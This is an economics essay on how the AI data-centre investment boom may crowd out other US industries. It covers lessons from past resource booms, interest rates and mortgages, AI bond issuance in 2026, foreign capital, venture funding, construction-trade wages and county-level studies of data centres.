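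Allcott and Keniston disagree with Jacobsen and Parker about the aftermath. In their data the boom and the bust cancel out, with no significant effect left by the end of the 1990s, and over the full period counties with more resources in the ground had real wages about 1 percent higher. The results probably differ because the studies compare different counties, and remote boomtowns fare worse. Jacobsen and Parker picked western counties where drilling surged and then collapsed, while Allcott and Keniston ranked counties across the country by their underground resources, and many of those had had a steady oil industry for decades.

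A boom can also affect a place differently from the people who lived there when it began, since people move. Jacobsen, Parker and Winikoff (2021), in *Are Resource Booms a Blessing or a Curse?*, used a survey that followed the same American households from 1969 to 2012. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Local residents living in oil-dependent counties experienced long-term effects*, households that lived in oil counties in 1980 earned $5,000 a year more than similar households elsewhere in 1975–79 and $6,900 more in 1980–84. From 1985 to 1992 they earned over $8,000 a year less. On net, the average household lost $7,600, and the whole loss fell on workers aged 25 to 54. Older workers delayed retirement.

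That net loss is small relative to the gains and losses behind it, and it depends on their timing. The gains came to about $60,000 over ten years, and the losses to somewhat more over the next eight. A household that saved all of the gains and earned 3 percent above inflation would have come out several thousand dollars ahead. Most people don't save like that, and few could have known in 1982 that the boom was nearly over.

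A more recent bust, in Appalachian coal, did more damage for each job lost. Cheap shale gas led power plants to stop buying coal, and the number of active Appalachian mines fell from 673 in 2011 to 307 in 2016. Nason and colleagues compared 81 counties where mines closed with 39 coal counties where the number of mines held steady or grew. By 2016, closures had left the affected counties with 4 percent fewer jobs and 14 percent less output than they would otherwise have had. By 2021, the gaps had grown to 6 and 17 percent. Unemployment looked better by then, mainly because people had left the labour force.

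Each coal job lost led to the loss of one other job, compared with about a third of a job in the 1980s. Nason and colleagues attribute the increase to pay. Coal workers earned 53 percent more than the local average in 1986 and 102 percent more in 2011, so each lost job took more spending out of the county. The mines' suppliers and service firms probably bore most of the further losses. The gas boom that enriched some counties also caused the coal bust that put miners in others out of work. A boom can therefore hurt another industry by replacing its product, even without competing with it for workers or money.

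### Conditions to check against AI

Several of these conditions can hold at once, and they can push the same industry in opposite directions, as the currency and the mining companies' orders did for Australian factories. The table's last column lists the evidence that would show whether each condition holds for AI.

| Condition | Other industries in past booms | Evidence to look for with AI |
|---|---|---|
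| The currency rises sharply | Lost: Australian farming, tourism and, later, manufacturing | A dollar stronger than it would be without AI, and falling sales for exporters outside AI |
| Interest rates rise | Lost: Australian housebuilding, despite rising rents | The part of the rise in mortgage rates that comes from AI borrowing and demand |
| New jobs go to people who would have been idle or moved away | Held steady: Appalachian manufacturing in the 1970s | Pay for electricians rising no faster than other pay, and few crews leaving other building sites |
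| The boom buys from local firms | Gained: suppliers in US oil counties | The share of AI spending that stays in the country, about a quarter on Furman's assumption |
| Skills or technology spread | Gained: other industries in Norway | Faster productivity growth in industries that use AI or supply data centres |
| The product replaces another industry's | Lost: Appalachian coal after shale gas | Falling sales in industries whose customers switch to AI |
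| The boom ends and its workers have few other uses for their skills | Lost: shops, builders and services in coal and oil counties | How much more data-centre workers earn than their neighbours, and how easily they find other work |

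## Savings, interest rates and money from abroad

Australia's mining boom held back housebuilding by raising interest rates. Krugman and Slok think the AI boom is doing the same in the United States, and the argument starts from how much saving is available to pay for investment. Whatever a country produces and does not consume, privately or through its government, is its national saving. Rearranging the GDP equation gives:

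investment = national saving + (imports − exports)

A country that imports more than it exports covers the difference by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets, so the bracketed term also equals the net inflow of money from abroad. (The current account, a broader measure, adds income such as dividends.) National saving is what households and companies save, minus the government's deficit.

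The identity holds no matter why investment changes, so it can't prove that AI displaced anything, but it does limit the ways a country can fund more AI investment. On Furman's narrow measure, the extra AI spending is 1.3 percent of GDP. Americans can save more, foreigners can send in more money, or other investment can fall, in any combination that adds up to that amount. If some workers are idle, the boom raises incomes and people save part of the increase, which makes it easier for saving to rise.

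The effect on the rest of the economy depends heavily on imports. When an American company buys servers from Taiwan and nothing else in trade changes, the trade deficit widens by the price of the servers, and foreigners acquire dollar assets of the same value. On Furman's assumption that three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, foreigners would in effect finance spending equal to 1 percent of GDP, leaving 0.3 percent to be financed at home. But if Americans also buy fewer foreign cars, so that the total deficit does not change, the whole 1.3 percent has to come from higher American saving or lower American investment in other things, which is about four times as much as in the first case.

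Households have not been saving more. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports the views of Alisdair McKay and Cristina Arellano, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Share prices rose 80 percent between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and July 2026, and McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. That implies added consumption of between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP. The personal saving rate is close to its historical low. So AI has raised the demand for savings, while the stock market wealth it created has reduced the supply.

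### From AI borrowing to fewer houses

An insurance company with $100 million to invest might normally buy Treasuries, the US government's bonds. If Amazon offers a bond that pays a little more and seems nearly as safe, the insurer may buy that instead. The Treasury still has to borrow the same amount, so it offers a higher yield to attract another buyer. Mortgage investors compare mortgages with Treasuries, so mortgage rates rise too. Some families give up on buying a house, and builders start fewer homes. A manufacturer that wants to borrow for a new plant also faces a higher rate.

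The Federal Reserve can add to the pressure. McKay judges that AI has so far raised demand more than the economy's capacity. With inflation above the Fed's 2 percent target, this gives the Fed a reason to keep short-term rates higher than it otherwise would, and bond investors who expect it to do so require higher long-term yields now.

Long-term rates jumped in 2026. Krugman (2026), in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*, puts the 30-year mortgage rate at about 6 percent just before the Iran war began in February and almost 7.3 percent around the start of October. That increase adds $431 to the monthly payment on a $500,000 mortgage. He thinks the AI boom's demand for funds is probably the biggest source of the surge, and that the war triggered it by changing what investors expected the Federal Reserve to do. A week earlier, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), he had called this his best guess and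 admitted some doubts.

### Why AI spending barely reacts to interest rates

If high interest rates slowed AI spending as much as they slow housing, the boom would limit itself. They don't, mainly because servers lose their value so fast. The yearly cost of holding an asset, known as the user cost of capital, is roughly:

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + share of value lost each year)

The cost of owning a $100 asset is its loss in value plus the interest on the $100, which the owner either pays to a lender or forgoes. Interest is most of the cost for a house that loses 2 percent of its value a year, but a small part for a server that loses 25 percent. The loss rates below are illustrative, and the data centre is one quarter building and three quarters servers.

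| Asset | Value lost per year | Yearly cost per $100, interest at 5% | Yearly cost per $100, interest at 6% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2% | $7.00 | $8.00 | 14% |
| Factory building | 3% | $8.00 | $9.00 | 13% |
| Factory machine | 10% | $15.00 | $16.00 | 7% |
| Data centre | 19.5% | $24.50 | $25.50 | 4% |
| Server | 25% | $30.00 | $31.00 | 3% |

The formula leaves out expected price rises, which make housing even more sensitive to interest rates. If a buyer expects the house to gain 3 percent in value a year, raising the interest rate from 5 to 6 percent increases the net cost from $4 to $5, or 25 percent.

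Homebuilding reacts even more than these percentages imply, because each year's new houses are few compared with those already standing. If people spent a fixed yearly amount on each kind of asset, and so wanted proportionally less of it when its cost rose, one more percentage point of interest would leave them wanting an eighth less housing and about 3 percent less server capacity. Companies replace a quarter of their servers every year, so they could make the full adjustment by cutting one year's purchases by an eighth. Houses wear out so slowly that builders would have to stop replacing them for six years to shrink the housing stock by an eighth. Actual households respond more slowly and by less, and a growing population needs more houses, but homebuilding still swings far more than the housing stock.

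Hyperscalers also expect returns well above any likely interest rate, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called much of their borrowing "almost yield-agnostic". According to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the big AI companies paid for nearly all of their capital spending out of retained earnings until late 2025, which insulated the build-out from credit markets. Since then their capital spending has outrun their cash.

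Chinn argues in Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* that borrowing leaves companies more exposed to high interest rates. They usually spend their own cash first, since it costs less than outside money, and sell bonds only when the cash runs out. Bond yields then set the cost of financing the next data centre, and investors may add a premium for risk.

Interest costs alone still look too small to stop the large AI companies from investing. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt by the end of 2026. An extra percentage point of interest on $800 billion would cost $8 billion a year, and only after the companies had refinanced all of it. Four of the hyperscalers plan to spend more than $720 billion in 2026. It would be a bigger obstacle if lenders refused to buy more bonds than if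 they charged an extra point. Matt Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, similarly argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine the pace of the build-out. Invesco is itself such a lender, so he has an interest in the subject.

### The bond market in 2026

According to the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, summarised in Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. The share of investment-grade bonds (those with high credit ratings) from non-financial companies that was tied to advanced computing rose from under 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent.

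Governments, banks and companies worldwide sold a record $6.61 trillion of bonds by late October, 15 percent more than a year earlier, according to *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Cloud companies and data-centre developers sold nearly $368 billion, over six times as much as a year before. They accounted for about a third of the worldwide increase, twice governments' share, and Amazon became the world's fourth-largest bond issuer. The total is probably too small to include ordinary US Treasury auctions, so the comparison with governments is weaker than it looks.

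Other estimates of AI debt range from under $300 billion to nearly $700 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in which debt is counted. The lowest estimates, $228 billion to $296 billion, cover bonds from five hyperscalers. Investment-grade AI bonds from all companies total about $368 billion, and estimates that add riskier bonds reach $570 billion to $680 billion. Even the Federal Reserve's total omits some private placements, which companies sell directly to a few large investors.

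Bond sales are a poor guide to how much of the country's saving AI uses. A company that pays for a data centre out of profits also uses saving, because it could have bought Treasuries with the money or paid it out to shareholders, who would have invested part of it. When hyperscalers moved from cash to bonds in late 2025, more of their demand for saving became visible in the bond market, but their total demand grew only as fast as their spending.

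Companies that sell many more bonds usually have to pay a wider spread, the extra yield over Treasuries that compensates investors for risk. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, reports figures from the market strategist Ed Yardeni that show a different pattern. Companies had issued about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the United States by the end of July, 27 percent more than a year earlier, yet spreads barely widened. Yardeni concluded that Treasury yields had risen instead, because money that would otherwise have gone to the government went into corporate bonds. The usual worry is the reverse, that government borrowing crowds out companies.

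The spreads are consistent with this. According to the Federal Reserve's November report, as summarized in 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*, Treasury yields had risen markedly since the previous report, while investment-grade spreads had changed little and high-yield spreads had widened slightly. But anything that raised Treasury yields, including an oil shock or a larger deficit, could also have left spreads little changed. Yardeni's version also needs investors to treat a hyperscaler's bond as almost the same as a Treasury. The less they do so, the more the extra supply widens the hyperscalers' own spreads.

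By September investors were making that distinction. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) describes a market split in two. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had to offer a large concession (extra yield to attract buyers) to complete a bond sale in August. Portfolio managers worried about how much more debt was coming, though they did not expect the hyperscalers to default. Some were reconsidering how much they could hold from one group of companies. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of bonds in 2027, 60 percent more than in 2026.

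Drug makers and insurers, meanwhile, sold their bonds easily. Spreads over Treasuries for companies outside AI stayed near record lows, because investors who wanted fewer AI bonds still had cash to invest. If AI made borrowing more expensive for these companies, it did so by raising Treasury yields.

Little had changed by late November, when investment-grade spreads were around 0.70 percentage points and total yields were high by the standards of the past ten years, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). Investors were paying more attention to whether projects would be finished and what collateral protected them, and spreads on Oracle's debt had widened. The hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation had grown by $323 billion. This comparison makes the debt look easier to carry than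 it is, because servers wear out in a few years and depreciation is one of these companies' largest costs. According to the same article, their free cash flow is expected to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 before recovering, so they will need lenders for at least another year, and debt on this scale makes the boom more fragile.

### How much of the rise in rates comes from AI

Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle estimate that AI debt has raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and has perhaps reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion, according to Axios's summary of their note. That reduction is roughly 0.2 percent of total private investment, which is about $5.5 trillion a year.

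The estimate fits the September bond market, where companies outside AI were borrowing easily, but it is less reassuring if Yardeni is right. If the 0.05 points measure how much AI bonds widened other companies' spreads, they leave out any rise in the Treasury yield, which affects all borrowers. The $10 billion may also leave out housing, the sector with the most to lose, because homebuyers don't borrow in the corporate bond market. Goldman's two numbers imply that a one-point rise in borrowing costs would cut non-AI investment by about $200 billion. If AI had caused a quarter of the 1.3-point rise in mortgage rates, and other borrowers faced the same increase, the loss would be about $65 billion, not counting housing. This is only a proportional guess, but it shows how much the size of the loss depends on the Treasury yield.

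Nobody has established that share. A quarter would be about 0.3 points. Scaling down the Australian mining boom gives a similar figure, 0.4 points, though that estimate is probably too high.

**The natural rate.** One way to look for crowding out is to examine how AI affects the natural rate of interest, the rate (after inflation) that keeps an economy at full employment with steady prices. If AI raises the natural rate, the Federal Reserve has to set higher rates to keep inflation from rising. McKay and Arellano give two reasons why the natural rate may have moved little.

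One reason the AI boom may not push up interest rates is that total investment has not risen. Private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because AI investment has grown while housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk. If companies and households together want no more funds than before, lenders have no reason to charge higher rates. McKay finds the flat total surprising, since a country with a great new opportunity would normally invest more.

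But crowding out would also keep total investment flat. If AI pushed up interest rates and the higher rates stopped people building houses, AI investment would replace housing investment. If housing had already slumped for other reasons, the slump would have freed savings for AI without any need for higher rates. Housing froze before most of the AI money arrived, so AI cannot have caused the original slump. It could have caused part of the further rise in mortgage rates in 2026, which came after four weak years for housing and may have prevented a recovery.

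Their other reason concerns consumption. In the standard theory the natural rate depends on how fast people expect their consumption to grow:

natural rate = impatience + s × expected growth of consumption per person

Impatience is the return people need to postpone spending, and s measures how much they dislike having less now than later. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against the future, which pushes rates up. Arellano points out that technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption. If the sector grew 5 percentage points a year faster, output growth would rise by 0.75 points and consumption growth by 0.35. With s equal to 1, the natural rate would also rise by 0.35 points. McKay also doubts that many households expect a richer economy to make them richer.

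Arellano says that AI "definitely is, in the short and medium run" a force raising the natural rate, but that other changes are offsetting it for now and that this offset would disappear if housing recovered. Lenzu says the natural rate will stay higher in the long run only if AI permanently raises the economy's growth rate. If AI instead raises the level of output once, the natural rate rises only during the transition.

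Investors had several reasons besides AI spending to demand higher yields in 2026. The federal deficit was on track for $2 trillion in the fiscal year, about 6 percent of GDP and more than four times Furman's narrow measure of AI spending. The government already owed $40 trillion. The Iran war had raised oil prices, and a strong economy was keeping inflation up. The European Central Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* attributes the considerable rise in long-term yields to inflation combined with worries about government finances. It reports that major central banks had been tightening policy in response to energy prices, and that markets expected more rate increases.

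Krugman rejects two of these explanations, fear of default and fear of runaway inflation, because he thinks the evidence available in early October did not support them. He accepts that investors forced to sell bonds to pay down their own debts added to the September rise. The strongest argument that AI raised yields is that AI borrowing grew several times over in a year, while large deficits were nothing new. But yields also rose in Europe, where companies are building far fewer data centres. An oil shock would have that effect, and so would AI investment if its demand for savings were large enough to raise rates around the world, because European investors can buy American bonds.

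The timing also doesn't fit AI well as an explanation, because AI spending climbed steadily through 2025 and 2026, while mortgage rates jumped after the war began and again in September. A steady cause can produce a sudden jump if investors notice it late, which is roughly Krugman's account, with the war as the trigger. But under that account it is very hard to say how much of the jump came from AI and how much from the war. AI probably explains some of the rise in rates in 2026, but the evidence does not show that it explains most of it.

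### Money from abroad

Foreign savings could ease much of the pressure on American borrowers. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) examine what happened to the U.S. external balance in earlier technology booms. They put the import share of high-technology equipment at about 90 percent, which matches Furman's figure for computers, and most of these imports come from East Asia.

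Fiori and colleagues use a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of itself and the others. The variables are output growth, the price of capital goods relative to consumer goods, labour productivity, import prices and the current account, measured quarterly from 1993 to 2019. The equations alone can't separate one cause from another, so the researchers add two assumptions about the long run. The first is that only an investment-specific shock, in which new equipment becomes cheaper or better and firms must buy it to benefit, can permanently change the relative price of capital goods. The second is that, of the remaining shocks, only a neutral one, which raises productivity without new equipment, can permanently change labour productivity.

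After an investment-specific shock of typical size (one standard deviation), investment rises about 2 percent in the first year and output about half a percent. Import prices rise about 1 percent. The current account deficit widens by about 0.2 percent of GDP for several quarters and then gradually narrows. Fiori and colleagues describe this widening as roughly 10 percent of the average deficit, which is 3 percent of GDP, although 0.2 is closer to 7 percent of 3. Neutral shocks hardly affect the external balance.

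Furman's $440 billion figure for the AI boom is 8 percent of total private investment, or about four typical shocks. That would widen the deficit by about 0.8 percent of GDP, close to the 1 percent implied by his import share. But this estimate assumes that total investment rises by 8 percent, and McKay finds that it has stayed flat as a share of GDP. If AI equipment has replaced other investment, the deficit need not widen much.

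A second problem is that the shocks in the study make capital goods cheaper. Fiori and colleagues say the AI boom resembles these shocks because computing equipment has become cheaper over the years, but they also report that computer and semiconductor prices have started to rise. A boom in which buyers bid up equipment prices differs from the ones they measured, and the imported equipment costs more. They think the drag on the current account could last longer this time because companies show no sign of slowing their purchases.

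Krugman compares the AI boom with the technology boom of the 1990s. Other investment also rose then, which he attributes mostly to very large inflows of foreign money that in effect paid for the technology. He sees no similar surge in foreign money now in the balance-of-payments data, which record a country's trade and financial dealings with the rest of the world.

The 1990s half of the comparison is accurate. The current account deficit grew from about 1.5 percent of GDP in 1995 to about 4 percent in 2000, so foreigners were supplying an extra 2.5 percent of GDP in savings. But Krugman's explanation leaves out the federal budget, which went from a deficit of nearly 4 percent of GDP in 1993 to a surplus of more than 2 percent in 2000. That shift freed even more saving than foreigners supplied, although households saved less over the same years. In 2026 the government is borrowing about 6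 percent of GDP. The AI boom may have neither the extra foreign saving nor the government saving that helped the 1990s boom.

His claim about the present fits the trade figures. Furman found that a shrinking deficit in other goods has offset some of the surge in AI equipment imports. To the extent that the two cancel out, net inflows have not grown, and Americans are paying for the servers by giving up something else. The starting point also differs from that of the dot-com boom. The current account deficit was already around 4 percent of GDP in 2024, as large as at the dot-com peak, but crowding out depends on how much foreign saving has increased since then.

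Yardeni's data seem at first to contradict Krugman. Over the year to August 2026, private foreign investors bought more American corporate bonds, net of sales, than Treasuries. Hyperscalers have also borrowed directly from foreign lenders, and the ECB's November review analyses big technology companies' growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market. So foreigners are lending to AI companies.

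The two findings are compatible, because the identity depends on the total inflow and Yardeni's figures describe what it buys. A Japanese pension fund that buys an Amazon bond instead of a Treasury helps Amazon but brings no new savings into the United States, and someone else, quite possibly an American, has to buy the Treasury. If Amazon spends the proceeds of a euro bond on a data centre in Ireland, the money never enters the American accounts. Foreign money can therefore finance a good deal of AI without easing the squeeze on American housing. Krugman appears to be right about the total on the evidence so far, though tariffs could account for part of the offset in the trade figures.

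### Venture capital and company IT budgets

Some of the money for AI comes from funds already meant for technology. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, raise a fixed sum from pension funds and other investors and invest it over several years. A fund that puts $300 million of its $500 million into AI has $200 million left for medical devices or batteries, whatever the interest rate.

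Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding, counted about $202 billion going into AI companies in 2025, close to half of the world's venture funding, up from $114 billion and about a third in 2024. This implies that funding for all other start-ups fell from around $220 billion to a little over $200 billion, a drop of perhaps a tenth at most. AI's share therefore grew mostly because total funding grew. Much of the new money also came in very large deals for a few AI developers, from large technology companies and state investment funds that would not otherwise have backed, say, a small battery firm. These totals probably understate what start-ups outside AI lost, because they don't capture the competition for engineers and investors' attention.

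Company IT budgets work in a similar way. Goldman's economists describe businesses that cut spending on other software and technology to pay large new bills for AI tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge. A firm with $10 million to spend on IT and a new $1 million AI bill may drop a software subscription and put off replacing its laptops. Software sellers and laptop makers lose the revenue that the AI provider gains, so Goldman expects little effect on GDP.

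Goldman finds the same displacement within the hyperscalers, where AI servers replace ordinary ones. Its measure of US AI investment already subtracts the drop in spending on ordinary servers. If a company spends $10 billion more on AI servers and $4 billion less on ordinary ones, the measure rises by $6 billion.

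## Construction workers, building sites and land

A company that has raised the money for a data centre still needs people to build it. General crews put up the shell much as they would a warehouse, and most of the cost comes afterwards. Electricians install the transformers, switchgear, batteries and cabling that bring power to the servers. Pipefitters and plumbers run the cooling pipes, and heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) technicians fit the chillers and fans. *Bottlenecked* (Hall, 2026), an analysis for the Canadian bank TD, puts electrical systems alone at 45 to 70 percent of construction costs.

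Data centres need large crews while they are being built but few permanent staff. According to a report for the state of Virginia, cited in Axios' *The Midwest's data center boom is heating up* (2025), a 250,000-square-foot data centre takes up to 1,500 people 12 to 18 months to build and then supports about 50 full-time jobs, half of them with contractors. Meta's site in Kansas City drew an average of 1,500 skilled tradespeople at its peak, according to the radio station KCUR (2026). *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) puts the permanent staff of a hyperscaler's campus at 50 to 200. A region that keeps adding buildings can employ its crews for longer, and Chmura, an economics consultancy, notes that the largest campuses can take decades to finish.

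### Why the trades grow slowly

An electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years, so someone who started in autumn 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031. Apprentices do useful work while they learn, but they need experienced electricians to supervise them, and Hall reports that about 30 percent of union electricians are at or near retirement age. Ed Brady, who runs a training institute for the homebuilding industry, told the news service The Center Square that five tradespeople retire for every two who enter the trades.

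Technology companies have begun to pay for training. Erlich (2026), in *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, mentions a $50 million Google programme to train more than 300,000 workers with the unions. That is under $170 a head, so unions and contractors must be bearing nearly all of the cost. Erlich also explains that young people hesitate to enter the trades because, although hourly pay is good, layoffs are routine, and the insecurity drives many people into steadier jobs that pay less. New apprentices are counting on the boom to still be running in 2030.

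Developers also build data centres where skilled workers are scarce, because they look for cheap power first. When several campuses start construction in one region, they use up the local supply of workers within months, and contractors then bring in crews from other states, according to Fortune (2026). Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, says developers will pay for the crews' travel, meals and housing.

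Immigration enforcement reduces the supply further. About a quarter of workers in the building trades were born abroad, and one in seven is undocumented, according to *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Undocumented workers are probably more common on housing sites than on large union projects such as data centres. If so, housebuilders lose workers to enforcement and to data centres at the same time, and a survey that counts only their unfilled jobs cannot show how much of the shortage comes from each.

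### How data centres outbid other customers

A contractor's gross margin is the share of a job's price left after paying for the crew, materials and other direct costs. Goldman Sachs economists found that gross margins on data-centre construction are more than twice as high as on non-tech projects, and that this has pulled resources away from other building, according to Axios. Suppose a contractor has one free crew and can build either a school at a 10 percent margin or a data centre at a 22 percent margin, each for $10 million. The school would have to pay about 12 percent more to give the contractor the same profit. Part of the difference in margins may compensate for risk, since data-centre clients are likely to be very unhappy if a project is late.

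Developers can afford this because labour is a small part of what they spend. Suppose wages make up a third of building costs for a house and for Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus. If workers get a 30 percent raise, the house costs 10 percent more to build. The campus costs only 3 percent more, or about $260 million, because $5.6 billion of the total goes on servers. If the servers lose a quarter of their value each year, leaving them idle costs about $117 million a month. The raise would pay for itself if it helped the campus open ten weeks sooner.

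Hall reports wage premiums of 20 to 30 percent. Burns & McDonnell, an engineering firm, cites the staffing company Kelly Services for raises of 25 to 30 percent when workers move to data centres. Revelio Labs' *Data Centers are Spreading the AI Boom Beyond Tech Hubs* (2026) gives 20 to 40 percent for workers with the relevant skills. These numbers probably overstate how much more a developer pays for the same hour of work, because the people who move are likely to be more skilled than average and part of the extra income is overtime. Erlich describes six-day weeks on these sites, which can bring a tradesperson's yearly pay above $100,000.

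Employers in other industries have complained to the Federal Reserve. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, heard in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that nobody could hire an HVAC technician because data centres were taking them all, according to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed*. *Chicago Fed’s Austan Goolsbee wants to get back to ‘old-school’ economics* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him on Midwestern firms that had scaled back their plans because construction workers cost too much. According to Axios's (2026) summary of the Fed's July regional survey, oilfield service companies around Dallas were losing skilled workers to power and AI projects, and a shortage of electricians around Philadelphia had delayed data centres themselves.

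Goolsbee calls this a "sector rebalance", which he distinguishes from overheating across the whole economy, though he thinks one could turn into the other. His accounts are good evidence that the competition exists, but they cannot show how many projects firms dropped. Some companies may also blame the price of electricians when the real problem is weak orders.

### What the official data show

Federal job counts are moving in the direction these employers describe. In the year to November 2026, residential contractors lost 27,800 jobs, while contractors who work on data centres, factories and offices gained 80,600, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*. She also reports an analysis of federal pay data by the accounting firm KPMG. In the first quarter of 2026, pay was 6.7 percent higher than a year earlier at non-residential electrical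 contractors and 2.6 percent higher at residential ones, the widest gap since at least 2000.

In the 12 states with the most data-centre construction, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7 percent a year between early 2024 and early 2026. KPMG compares this with about 4 percent for all industries nationwide. The same trades in other states would be a better comparison, since electricians' pay may be rising faster than average everywhere. Some of the increase could also be overtime, since the figures measure weekly rather than hourly pay.

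Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, compared construction employment across states, as the journalist Once (2026) reports in *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce*. Since late 2021, non-residential construction employment has grown 13.2 percent more than residential in the typical state among the ten with the heaviest data-centre spending, compared with 3.5 percent more in other states. Among electricians, plumbers and HVAC contractors, the gap is 17.7 percent, against 4.6 percent elsewhere. Oxford estimates that up to 45,000 more people would be building homes if the ten states had followed the rest of the country, a little over 1 percent of the roughly 3.3 million people who work in American homebuilding.

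Data centres may not explain the whole gap. Arizona, Ohio and Texas, three of the ten states, also began building very large chip factories after 2021, and these need the same trades. Oxford's wage comparison partly avoids this problem by measuring pay in commercial building, which includes data centres, against pay in industrial building. This relative pay rose 8.8 percent in the ten states and 3.6 percent elsewhere, a difference Oxford calls "suggestive rather than statistically conclusive".

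Data centres may have drawn electricians away from housing, or housebuilders may have let them go because high mortgage rates left too few buyers. Pay is growing by only 2.6 percent, which suggests that housebuilders aren't fighting to keep their crews but doesn't rule out a shortage. KPMG studied counties where immigration enforcement shrank the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013. Construction wages there did not rise, but builders put up fewer homes, and within three years comparable new homes cost 12 to 17 percent more. A site without labourers probably needs fewer electricians too, so a shortage can raise house prices without raising wages.

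In a September 2026 survey by the National Association of Home Builders, an average of 47 percent of builders reported worker shortages across nine trades, up from 42 percent in April 2025. That share was higher than at any time in the boom of 2004 to 2006, when builders started more than 1.8 million homes a year, compared with about 1.36 million in 2025. The association blames competition from data centres in particular.

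But weak demand, more than a shortage of workers, was probably the main limit on homebuilding in 2026. If workers had been the main limit, new houses should have sold fast and at rising prices. Instead, builders were cutting prices and offering incentives in October to clear unsold homes, and in November their confidence fell to its lowest since 2012. Simonson likewise attributes most of the slump to mortgage rates and house prices. Oxford says the build-out is cushioning the weak housing market by employing people who would otherwise have less work, and that the squeeze will come when mortgage rates fall and builders want their crews back.

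### Counties with data centres

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a county as its data centres grow. They used a commercial database to add up the yearly revenue of the data centres in each of about 3,130 American counties, then compared the growth in that revenue since 1995 with changes in jobs, incomes and prices by 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020.

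Companies build data centres in counties with cheap power, good connections and strong growth, so a simple comparison would credit data centres with growth that would have happened anyway. Alvarez and colleagues therefore used only the part of data-centre growth that two older facts about a county could predict. They multiplied the county's distance from a long-haul fibre-optic node by the growth of data-centre revenue in China, and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980 by revenue growth in the rest of the world, excluding the United States. A tax break that a county offered in 2012 affects neither its distance from a node nor its 1980 share.

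The table shows their 1995 to 2020 estimates for a county whose data-centre revenue grows to about 2.7 times its original level, a rise of one logarithmic unit. In the last column they compare counties only with others in the same state.

| Outcome | All counties | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6%* |
| Data-processing employment | +29% | +25% |
| Employment in constructing buildings | +7.1% | +0.3%* |
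| Number of business establishments | +6.2% | +6.3% |
| Total wages on tax returns | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| Number of tax returns | +5.9% | +4.2% |
| House prices, in points of their 1995 level | +17.7 | +13.6 |
| Electricity price | +0.9% | +0.1%* |

*Approximate percentages, from differences in logarithms. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant.*

Without the data-processing jobs, the gain in total employment is almost the same, 3.8 percent, so nearly all of it came from other industries. Construction employment rose most in the early periods, by roughly 80 percent through 2005 and 60 percent through 2010, which fits the building phase. Total wages and the number of tax returns both rose 5.9 percent, which implies that counties gained people but the average person earned no more. The 17.7-point gain in house prices, measured against their 1995 level, is about 8 percent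 of the 2020 price, because prices in the typical county roughly doubled over the 25 years. Alvarez and colleagues point out that higher prices help owners and hurt renters and people hoping to buy.

The method has a serious weakness. Chinese revenue growth and growth in the rest of the world are the same for every county in a given period, so multiplying by them rescales the comparison without changing which counties count as exposed. The estimates therefore depend on comparing counties that were close to fibre, or had many urban graduates in 1980, with other counties. Cities with many graduates have prospered since 1995 for many reasons besides data centres. As a check, Alvarez and colleagues also estimated the effect of having a data centre at all, and got a rise in total employment of more than 17 percent, which is very unlikely to come from a building with 50 to 200 permanent staff.

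In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the college measure with one based on the terrain that made some long-distance fibre routes cheap to build, and on the points where a data centre can join the fibre. The new measure is more credible because it does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern expansion. With it, they still find that employment, construction, incomes and house prices rise.

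Results from other studies vary considerably. Yue and Zeng compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. They reported in Fortune (2026) that employment rose about 0.9 percent in the first three years and 3.5 percent in the longer term, and that building permits rose 16 percent. This is evidence against data centres stopping other local building, though the gains were larger where contractors and other firms were already nearby.

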